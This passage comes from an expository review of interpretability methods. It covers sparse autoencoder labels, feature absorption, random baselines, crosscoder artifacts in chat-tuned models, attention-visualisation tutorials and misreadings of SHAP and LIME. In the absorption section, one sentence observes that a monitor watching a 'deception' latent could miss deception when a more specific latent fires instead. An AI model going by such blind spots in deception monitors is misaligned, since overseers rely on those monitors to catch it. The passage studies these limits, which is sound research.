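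Automated scores can easily miss such failures. In a common test, a language model uses the label to guess which of 100 texts activate the latent, where the 50 that don't are chosen at random. As with OpenAI's neuron scores, random texts rarely expose a bad label, since they would almost never include a French sentence about a living room. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi instead look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. They report that existing labels tend to be too broad and to leave out polysemanticity, and propose labels with several components, which a program revises step by step.

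### Why a latent can miss the word "short"

Training can leave odd gaps in what a latent responds to, so better labels cannot fix every mismatch. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a word. They prompted the model to name the letter, trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for the latent whose encoder weights best matched each probe.

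One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle), about a fifth of the first latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activation.

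Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the effect was no longer significant. So the model was using the first letter, but for this word the SAE had encoded that information in a different latent, which they call absorption.

The sparsity penalty favors a dictionary in which a latent stays off even though its feature is present. Suppose the word "short" has two features, "starts with S" and "short", whose directions are at right angles and which each have strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each feature needs both latents for this word, and their activations add up to 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can produce the same vector alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.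 Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty as long as its "starts with S" latent stays off.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent switched off whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent had a direction that mixed the two features' directions.

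"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds that others had published. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so training a bigger SAE doesn't solve the problem. The paper's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents don't fire at all and a single other latent dominates. The paper also tested only latents for the first letter of a word. But many other concepts imply more general ones, so the same problem could occur there. A company that monitored a "deception" latent could miss a common kind of deception because a more specific latent fired instead.

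### Dictionaries of different sizes

The contents of a dictionary also depend on its size, which the researcher chooses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in the smallest one. Adding these latents to the smallest SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed.

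One latent in the larger of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on GPT-2 responded to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3 to it, and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were considerably worse on text where this latent was active. Someone who searched only the smaller SAE might have concluded that GPT-2 does not represent the phrase. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept.

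Larger dictionaries also split and combine the latents found in smaller ones. A latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry, and Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lower-case one. Combinations are more misleading than splits, which can be harmless. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with room for nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. That description is sparser, so training will favour it even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

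To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a large dictionary. It represented each direction using about four of its 2,304 entries. The entries for the Albert Einstein latent included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts and asked to pick the matching latent from five, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

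The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of the Einstein latent. The remainder could be specific to Einstein, in which case the latent is more than a combination of the parts. Even so, the result undermines the idea that each latent is a basic unit.

Lin and Liu go further and say that, without one correct set of units, the decomposition is "arbitrary up to rotation". Experiments by Leask and colleagues don't support that. The researchers moved latents between dictionaries without rotating them, and many latents in the larger dictionary had close matches in the smaller one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also found overlap between dictionaries of different sizes, though they used different models. Larger dictionaries seem to keep much of what smaller ones contain and add to it. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing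 the one that suits the task.

### Dictionaries for random transformers

SAE features could also receive sensible labels without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomised-network test to SAEs for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on three random versions: one with every weight replaced by noise of the same mean and variance, one that kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest, and the model as it was before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

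A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled 100 latents from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether highlighted tokens activated each latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models. This agrees with an earlier comparison by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

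Defenders of SAEs replied that the labelling score explains much of the result. Latents that activate on a single token are the easiest to label. A random transformer has plenty of these, because each token always enters with the same vector and random layers don't erase it. Heap and colleagues' examples from random networks include latents for "small", "tasks" and "papers". Most of these latents are trivial, but they score well because their labels make it easy to predict when they activate.

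Data from Heap and colleagues support this reply. The researchers measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features, while in the random models it stayed low. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well, a difference the average score does not show.

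The SAEs also reconstructed activations from random models about as well as those from trained ones, which the reply doesn't explain. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure already present in the text. If the input is *x* = *Gz*, where *z* is a list of feature values, most of them zero, then multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WG*)*z*. The same sparse list *z* still describes the output, with different directions. An SAE can therefore recover regularities of the text from an untrained network.

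Heap and colleagues first released their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later changed the title to fault the metrics instead, which is closer to what they showed. They say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A newer test, from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), keeps the trained model and randomises the SAE instead. The paper starts with artificial activations whose true features are known. Each activation combines about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The paper trains four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features (cosine similarity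 above 0.8), while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its dictionary is wrong. The test is demanding because it fits 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, and real activations may be easier or harder to decompose.

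Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B. The first had fixed, random decoder directions. The second had fixed, random encoder weights, so training could adjust only the decoder and each latent's threshold. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

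The abstract's claim that these baselines match fully trained SAEs holds mostly for the soft-frozen ones. Their labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a trained SAE. They also did as well as trained SAEs or better in causal editing, where researchers swap latents to change one fact about a city while leaving others alone. The fully frozen baselines fell behind on several measures. They explained 58% to 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE and 79% for a soft-frozen one, and they scored around 0.6 on causal editing, compared with about 0.73.

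The term "soft-frozen" also suggests a tighter restriction than the actual one. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its original one. Chanin and colleagues' "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 and still supplied the first letter of a word, so a soft-frozen latent has ample room to learn.

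The probing result is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues tried to detect concepts such as a language or a profession from the single best latent. Accuracy was 0.65 with random encoder weights, 0.70 with a trained SAE and 0.50 with guessing. Among tens of thousands of random patterns, some will match almost any concept fairly well, so finding one latent that tracks a concept is poor evidence that the SAE learned it. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and they suggest requiring new designs to beat the restricted versions by a clear margin.

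### Latents against ordinary probes

If latents correspond to a model's concepts, they should help with practical tasks, especially when data are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from grammar to whether a headline made the front page. They trained probes on the latents that differed most between the two classes and compared these probes with five standard methods that used the raw activations.

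The evaluation simulated a researcher who chooses the best method for each task using validation data, so that test results couldn't influence the choice. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance. It didn't help when training examples were few or one class was rare, and SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data came from a different source.

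An earlier Anthropic result had slightly favoured SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison could produce such an advantage. Their own SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when they used only the last token of a text. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value over the whole text, while the competing probes still used only the last token. The earlier study had given its baseline the highest value of each activation coordinate, which makes little sense if the coordinates have no special meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%.

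These results are stronger evidence against the latents having a practical advantage than against their being the model's true features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a list of the true features might improve a probe only a little, because an ordinary linear probe can already find a good direction from labelled examples.

### Steering with a latent

Steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activations, tests whether the latent affects the model's output, which its label cannot show. Anthropic's steering demonstrations made SAEs widely known. Researchers who repeated them with open-source SAEs for Llama 3.1 could also extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They also struggled to distinguish latents with similar themes.

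*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small steering experiment with three candidate "reasoning" latents in Gemma-3-12B. The model's accuracy was as follows on competition mathematics (AIME) and on difficult science questions (GPQA):

| Latent | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
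| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

No latent improved the model's reasoning, but two of the scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so the steering probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all. The paper doesn't treat steering as a reliable test of a reasoning feature, because simple changes of wording can improve these scores too. A latent can be active during reasoning without controlling it. The title of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes the same distinction between an "activation regime" and a "causal axis".

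### Concepts that seemed unique to chat models

The sparsity penalty can also create an apparent scientific finding. Developers turn a base model, which simply continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. To see what this changes, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that describes both models at once. Each latent has one activation *f*ⱼ but two directions, *d*ⱼ(base) and *d*ⱼ(chat), and the penalty is

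*λ* Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(|*d*ⱼ(base)| + |*d*ⱼ(chat)|).

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways the sparsity penalty could produce "chat-only" crosscoder latents, whose base direction has almost zero length, even when the base model had the concept. These latents are easily mistaken for concepts the model acquired in chat training.

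The first is shrinkage. If a concept has strength *s* in one model and the crosscoder records it as *r*, the loss from that model is (*s* − *r*)² + *λr*. This loss is smallest at *r* = *s* − *λ*/2, or at zero if *s* is less than *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, the crosscoder records a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model as 0.8 and 0. The concept then looks unique to the chat model, even though the base model also has it at a lower strength.

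The second is what Minder and colleagues call decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a concept shared by the base and chat models with one latent that has a direction for each model, or with two latents, one for each model, that are always active together. The penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

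They then measured how much of each supposedly chat-only latent was present in the base model. They found the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fitted the base model's activations, and divided it by the same figure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They could also distinguish decoupling from shrinkage by separating what the crosscoder had reconstructed from what it had missed. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents classed as chat-only were not specific to the chat model.

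The remedy was to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize the length of a direction. BatchTopK also limits how many latents can be active, so using two latents for one concept leaves room for fewer others. Most of the chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed the check. One activated strongly on "When were you scared?", a question about the model itself, but much less on "When are people scared?". Others responded to false statements by the user or to particular kinds of harmful request.

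Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affected the model's behaviour. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the real chat model's. For the first few words of a response, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the latents that mattered.

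Part of the original conclusion therefore holds, because chat training does produce latents that the base model hardly uses. But we can't tell from the crosscoder whether such a latent is a new concept or an old one that now responds to different text. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error also accounted for at least as much of the difference between the base and chat models as its latents did.

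### Latents as hypotheses

Many SAE researchers make the more modest claim that a latent suggests something worth checking. One example is the ten latents that together traced a model's character count in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Kantamneni and colleagues give two more. In one, a latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels.

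The other latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's, but it responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary probes could also reveal both problems. SAEs still have a practical advantage, because researchers can look up ready-made labels on public sites, and a set of latents can point to several causes while a single probe gives one direction.

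Training methods have improved too, although the gains vary. BatchTopK made crosscoders much more trustworthy, but it did badly on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where TopK did best. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight but not statistically significant upward trend in probing performance.

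## How tutorials and software libraries spread and correct errors

Few researchers write their own code to extract attention weights, score input features or find the texts that activate a neuron. Most learn the method from a tutorial and run an existing library, so one misleading picture or setting can affect many papers. Errors often start with a simplified picture of how a model works. Somebody writes a tool that draws such pictures with one line of code, users keep the default settings, and researchers publish the output as a figure and treat it as an explanation.

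The evidence that tutorials and software libraries spread errors is uneven. The web pages that carried the best-known attention picture credit one another, so its path from blog post to tool is documented. Researchers have also watched data scientists misread the output of popular tools, and have counted unsupported claims in published papers. But none of this work traces an author's mistake to a particular tutorial. The claim that tutorials cause the errors is an inference from their popularity and from how closely their wording resembles the errors in papers.

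### The picture of "it" and "animal"

Google introduced the transformer to a wide audience in a blog post, *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), which presented two English sentences with their French translations. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", "it" refers to the animal, and in the other sentence "it" refers to the street. The two nouns have different genders in French, so a translator has to work out which one "it" refers to. The transformer translated both sentences correctly, but the Google Translate model of the time did not.

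The post then includes a picture of how much attention "it" gave to each of the other words. Uszkoreit wrote that the picture "sheds some light on how the network made the decision" and that the amount of attention "reflects its choice". According to the caption, the picture shows one of eight attention heads, between the fifth and sixth layers.

This is better evidence than most attention figures offer, because the attention shifted from one noun to the other when the meaning changed. But it doesn't show that this head determined which noun "it" refers to. By the fifth layer, the vector at "it" already contains information from other words, so an earlier layer could have determined the referent. The post reports no experiment that changed the head's weights and checked the French pronoun.

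*The Illustrated Transformer* (Alammar, 2018) used only the first sentence, removing the comparison that had made the picture informative. The tutorial says that when the model processes "it", "self-attention allows it to associate 'it' with 'animal'". A reader who sees one sentence and one head can't tell whether the attention depends on the meaning or whether the head would link "it" to "animal" in any sentence with those words.

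Alammar did include caveats. He says in the introduction that he will "oversimplify things a bit", and a later picture adds a second head that focuses on "tired". Another shows all eight heads, and he comments that things "can be harder to interpret" that way. The famous picture shows one of the 48 attention patterns that an encoder with six layers of eight heads produces for a single sentence.

The tutorial's arithmetic is correct and includes the value vectors, but two of its remarks encourage the errors described earlier. One is that small attention weights "drown-out irrelevant words", which is safe to assume only if the value vectors have similar lengths. The other is that a word will "clearly" give its highest score to its own position. That doesn't follow from the formula, because the model uses different matrices to compute the two vectors it compares. Some heads mostly attend to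 the previous word instead.

*The Illustrated Transformer* lists translations into ten languages and courses at Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon that have featured it. It also links to a notebook in Google's Tensor2Tensor library, where readers can examine a model's attention with an interactive version of the picture.

### One line of code

BertViz grew out of that notebook's viewer, written by Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig (2019) adapted the viewer to BERT and GPT-2 and added new views. The abstract claims that attention "can also help to interpret a model" by showing how much weight the model gives to different inputs. The introduction repeats the claim but adds a caveat that the abstract omits, citing Jain and Wallace, that attention's value for explaining individual predictions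 "may be limited".

One of Vig's examples closely resembles Google's. GPT-2 continued a story about a doctor and a nurse, and in one head "She" attended strongly to "nurse" while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig first says, with suitable caution, that the model's way of resolving pronouns "may encode gender bias", but a few lines later presents the head as an example of "identifying a source of potential model bias". Identifying a source would require altering the head and checking whether the bias changed.

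The *BertViz* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows that plotting a model's attention weights takes little work. The user loads a model with a setting that makes it return the weights, then calls `head_view(attention, tokens)`. The function receives the weights and tokens but not the value vectors, so it can't show how much each position contributed. Vig's paper on the tool mentions displaying value vectors as future work. The standard library doesn't return the query and key vectors, from which a head computes its weights, so viewing those required modified copies of three models.

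Convenience is probably one reason papers show attention weights so much more often than contributions, although nobody has tested this. The BertViz repository dates to December 2018, before Jain and Wallace's paper came out, and had 7,356 stars by April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. Stars measure interest, but not what users concluded from the pictures.

Teaching material often presents BertViz as a way to explain models. A textbook chapter, Packt's *Interpreting Black Box Transformer Models*, starts by installing and running BertViz and focuses on "ready-to-use visual interfaces", leaving most explanation methods outside its scope. A tutorial from the MLOps Community introduces attention viewers with the remark that transformers "are not inherently interpretable" but that people have tried to build "post-hoc explainability tools". These descriptions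 have some basis, since BertViz does make part of the computation visible, but a student who first learns about it as an explanation tool has less reason to ask what it leaves out.

### What SHAP and LIME calculate

Outside language research, the most popular explanation libraries are SHAP and LIME. Both work with nearly any model and give each input feature, such as a customer's age or monthly spending, a score for its influence on a prediction.

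SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in *S* have this person's values and the others vary. With two features, the score of the first is

*φ*₁ = ½[*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})].

It averages what feature 1 adds when it comes first and what it adds when feature 2 is already known. The scores of all features add up exactly to the difference being explained.

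For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, each score reduces to

*φ*ᵢ = weight × (this person's value − average value).

Suppose a model predicts salary in thousands of dollars and adds 2 for each year of experience. If the average in the dataset is 10 years, someone with 4 years gets a score of 2 × (4 − 10) = −12 for experience. That score is correct, because having less experience than average lowers the prediction. But a researcher who reports that experience has a negative effect on salary is wrong, because each additional year raises the prediction.

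Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, identify this as a basic reason SHAP scores don't match marginal effects. A marginal effect is how the outcome in the data varies with one feature when the others stay fixed. They suggest dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average, which recovers the 2 in the example.

LIME generates artificial cases near the one being explained, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to closer cases. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. By default, LIME first divides each numerical feature into quartiles, so a coefficient describes the effect of being in a particular quartile rather than the effect of, say, one more year of experience. If one quartile runs from 10 to 15 years, a change from 12 to 13 does not change the linear model's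 prediction.

Ragodos and colleagues switched this default off in their tests to give LIME a better chance. The developers chose the default because quartiles avoid problems with features on different scales. But a user who doesn't know about the setting will probably read the coefficient as an ordinary slope.

### Two inputs that carry the same information

Even a perfect explanation of a model can be wrong about the world. Suppose an outcome equals 2*x*₁, and the dataset also contains *x*₂, which is nearly identical to *x*₁ but has no effect on the outcome. Three models would then predict almost equally well. For a case in which both inputs are 3 above average, SHAP would give these scores if it varies the two inputs separately:

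| Model | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x*₁ | 6 | 0 |
| 2*x*₂ | 0 | 6 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 3 | 3 |

Each row correctly describes its model, but in the second row all the credit goes to an input that does nothing. Another way to compute the scores accounts for the inputs moving together, and it gives 3 and 3 for all three models. Neither method can identify the cause, because both rely on predictions that are the same whichever input the model uses.

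SHAP's own documentation includes a fuller example, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. In it, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the true effect of every variable. They trained a standard prediction model on eight features and applied SHAP. In the usual bar chart, the three most important features were the discount a customer received, the advertising money spent on them, and the number of bugs they reported.

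| Feature | Effect suggested by SHAP | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive |
| Advertising | Positive | None |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |

None of the top three features had the effect that its SHAP plot suggested. The plot for bug reports is the easiest to explain. Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often, but the company has no record of how much they need it. This unrecorded need also explains the plot for discounts, because sales staff gave discounts mainly to customers who seemed likely to leave.

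In the advertising example, the features carry duplicate information. The simulated company spent more on advertising to heavy users and to customers who had recently upgraded, and both groups tended to renew anyway. The model could have used those two features directly, but its training favours simple solutions, and advertising spend summarised both in one number. Dillon and colleagues point out that nothing about this result looks wrong, so a marketing department might well act on the advice to advertise more, even though an engineer would dismiss advice to add more bugs.

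The apparent effect of advertising on renewal disappeared (*p* = 0.85) after accounting for usage and upgrades with a method from causal inference. The method predicts both advertising and renewal from the other features, then checks whether the prediction errors are related. It works only if the confounders have been measured, so it can't correct the results for discounts and bug reports. SHAP did get one feature right, the state of the regional economy, which was independent of everything else in the simulation.

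Users sometimes mistake a score for a marginal effect, as in the salary example, or a marginal effect for a cause. Dividing the score by the distance from the average corrects the first mistake but not the second. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, had already analysed Shapley values in terms of conditional independence, that is, whether a feature adds any information once the others are known. In the table of three models, *x*₂ adds none, even when its score is 6.

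### What data scientists made of the output

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether people who build models professionally notice such problems. They gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a notebook with census data, a model trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and six used InterpretML, which fits a simpler kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

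The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. They also included education twice, as a category and as a number, to split its importance between the two.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with the ages, and only three noticed the duplicated education feature. The participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

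All participants had received a printed tutorial based on the tools' documentation and examples, so a lack of teaching material was not the cause. Several relied on the tools' reputation instead. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another had not fully understood SHAP values but assumed that such a popular package showed them for a reason. This is some of the most direct evidence that people can trust a library because it is popular, without understanding what it computes.

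In a follow-up survey of 197 people, about half saw charts in which the researchers had reordered the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were no less confident than the other respondents that the explanations were reasonable, but they were less confident in the model. The drop in confidence is somewhat reassuring, because it means that respondents paid attention to the charts. Whichever version they saw, respondents tended to consider the model ready for use. Only 18.3% gave it a low rating for deployment, and another 14.2% were neutral.

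People who used InterpretML read the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, so the design of a tool matters. However, every participant had one of the two tools, so the study can't show whether the tools made people worse at finding problems or helped less than their users believed. Survey respondents also couldn't explore the data themselves, which would have made some problems easier to find.

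### From the tool to published papers

Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, searched for published papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem, mentioned SHAP or LIME, and called the model explainable or interpretable. Of the 187 papers that qualified, 152 (81%) had not evaluated the explanations at all, even though a case study would have counted as an evaluation.

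| How the paper explained its model | Evaluated | Not evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 10 | 92 |
| LIME | 3 | 14 |
| Several methods combined | 6 | 13 |
| A new method | 16 | 33 |

Among the papers that used SHAP alone, 90% had no evaluation, compared with 67% of those that proposed a new method. This may be because people trust a library more than their own invention, but journals also usually require evidence that a new method works, which could explain the whole gap.

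Mainali and Weber considered only open-access papers, and one person read them all, so 81% is not a reliable estimate for the whole literature. A missing evaluation also doesn't make an explanation wrong. The count shows how often papers presented the library's output without evaluating it. The review didn't record how the tools were configured, so we can't tell how many papers kept the default settings.

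Ragodos and colleagues measured how often researchers make a more specific error, using an explanation of a model as evidence about the data. They reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used either one to produce explanations. In 42% of these, the authors drew conclusions about the real relationship between a feature and an outcome. Some said a feature had a positive or negative effect, some ranked features by importance, and others named the few that mattered most.

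For instance, one of these papers claimed to have found which smartphone features customers prefer, and another advised hotel managers to plan their services around the SHAP results. A third recommended a prediction model with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS" (ordinary least squares), the regression method that economists use to estimate such relationships.

Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, which should have been an easy case. Both methods still often failed to match the true effects, sometimes even getting the sign wrong, and they did worse as the number of features grew. The mismatch remained when the features were independent and the model predicted well. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not.

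A defender of SHAP could fairly object that these tests measure how well it estimates effects in the data, which its developers never claimed it could do. Ragodos and colleagues largely agree, since they direct their criticism at the papers that use SHAP this way. They recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

The practice has not obviously declined. A 2026 version of the same review found it in about 42.5% of 181 papers, almost exactly the earlier share. The two versions cover overlapping sets of papers, so comparing them can't reveal a small recent change. The comparison also doesn't support the 2024 paper's description of a growing trend, except that the number of papers has grown. SHAP and LIME had each been cited more than 12,500 times by May 2023, so even a constant share means more doubtful claims every year.

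### Neuron viewers and gated activations

Interpretability tools also contain design choices that users may not notice. A neuron viewer shows texts that activate a chosen neuron. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes several of these viewers. Neuroscope, which Neel Nanda released in 2022, shows little besides each neuron's strongest activations. Such evidence has led researchers to label whole neurons after their top examples. The neuron viewer in Transformer Debugger, from 2024, includes texts from several activation ranges, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%, so users can check whether a label also fits weaker activations.

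The older viewers share another assumption, which newer models have made obsolete. They treat a neuron as a single number passed through a function such as ReLU, so that a large positive value means "on" and anything else means roughly "off". Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use gated neurons instead. Such a neuron reads two numbers from the residual stream, a gate value *g* and an input value *i*, and multiplies them:

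activation = Swish(*g*) × *i*, where Swish(*g*) = *g*/(1 + *e*^(−*g*)).

This is the version in Llama, and Gemma's differs only slightly. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, but slightly below zero when *g* is negative. The neuron then adds its output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream. Both *g* and *i* can have either sign, so there are four cases:

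| *g* | *i* | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.57 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.57 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.43 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.43 |

The activation is positive in two of the cases, but it is twenty times as large when both numbers are positive as when both are negative. A list of the strongest positive activations will therefore consist almost entirely of texts where both numbers are positive.

GLUScope sorts the texts by these four cases. Gerstner and Schütze show why this is useful with a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B, whose output vector closely matches the word "again". From the neuron's weights, they expected *g* and *i* usually to have the same sign, so that the neuron would mostly promote "again". But when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text, 67.7% of the activations had a positive *g* and a negative *i*, which pushes the prediction away from "again".

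When both numbers were positive, the texts with the strongest activations had no obvious theme. The clearest pattern appeared when both were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. Many of those texts stopped where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". A default can hide a pattern as well as suggest a false one, since somebody with an older viewer would have seen only the confusing examples and might have given up on the neuron.

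The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also partly a matter of convention. If we reverse the signs of both the weights that produce *i* and the output vector, the two changes cancel, and the neuron adds exactly the same thing to the residual stream. But every activation in the list would change sign, so a viewer that shows only positive activations would display different texts even though the model behaves identically.

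GLUScope fixes one default by reporting how often each case occurs and the average activation, but it keeps another by showing only the 16 strongest text examples in each case. The evidence for the "again" pattern therefore still comes from top examples that the researchers read by eye. The GLUScope website covers a few selected neurons from one model.

### Settings that change the measurement

Some library settings change a model's activations. TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and altering activations, normally adds a special token to the start of every text. The popular Hugging Face library doesn't always do this, as Gerstner and Schütze mention when they explain their own choice. Every later position can attend to the extra token, so two people can get different activations from the same sentence and model without either making a mistake.

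Researchers also often rewrite a model's weights into a more convenient form before analysing them. For example, a normalisation step might multiply the second coordinate of an activation by 3 before a neuron applies the weights (1, 1). If researchers remove the multiplication and change the weights to (1, 3), the neuron computes exactly the same value, but the two weight vectors point in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. A claim that a neuron's weights match the direction for some word can therefore depend on which version the researcher compared. Gerstner and Schütze refer readers to the procedure they followed, so others can repeat the comparison.

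Choices about ablation are similar but have larger consequences, since they can determine which components end up in a circuit. Each of these defaults may be sensible, but researchers make an error when they report a property of the chosen setting as a property of the model.

### Warnings in the documentation

Tutorials and libraries also spread corrections, and sometimes the people who built a tool write them. Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP with Su-In Lee in 2017, co-wrote the subscription example with four others. The article was public by June 2021, when the reading log *What I Read* (2021) linked to it. Dillon and colleagues write, "Making correlations transparent does not make them causal", and they supply the code, so readers can reproduce the failure in a few minutes.

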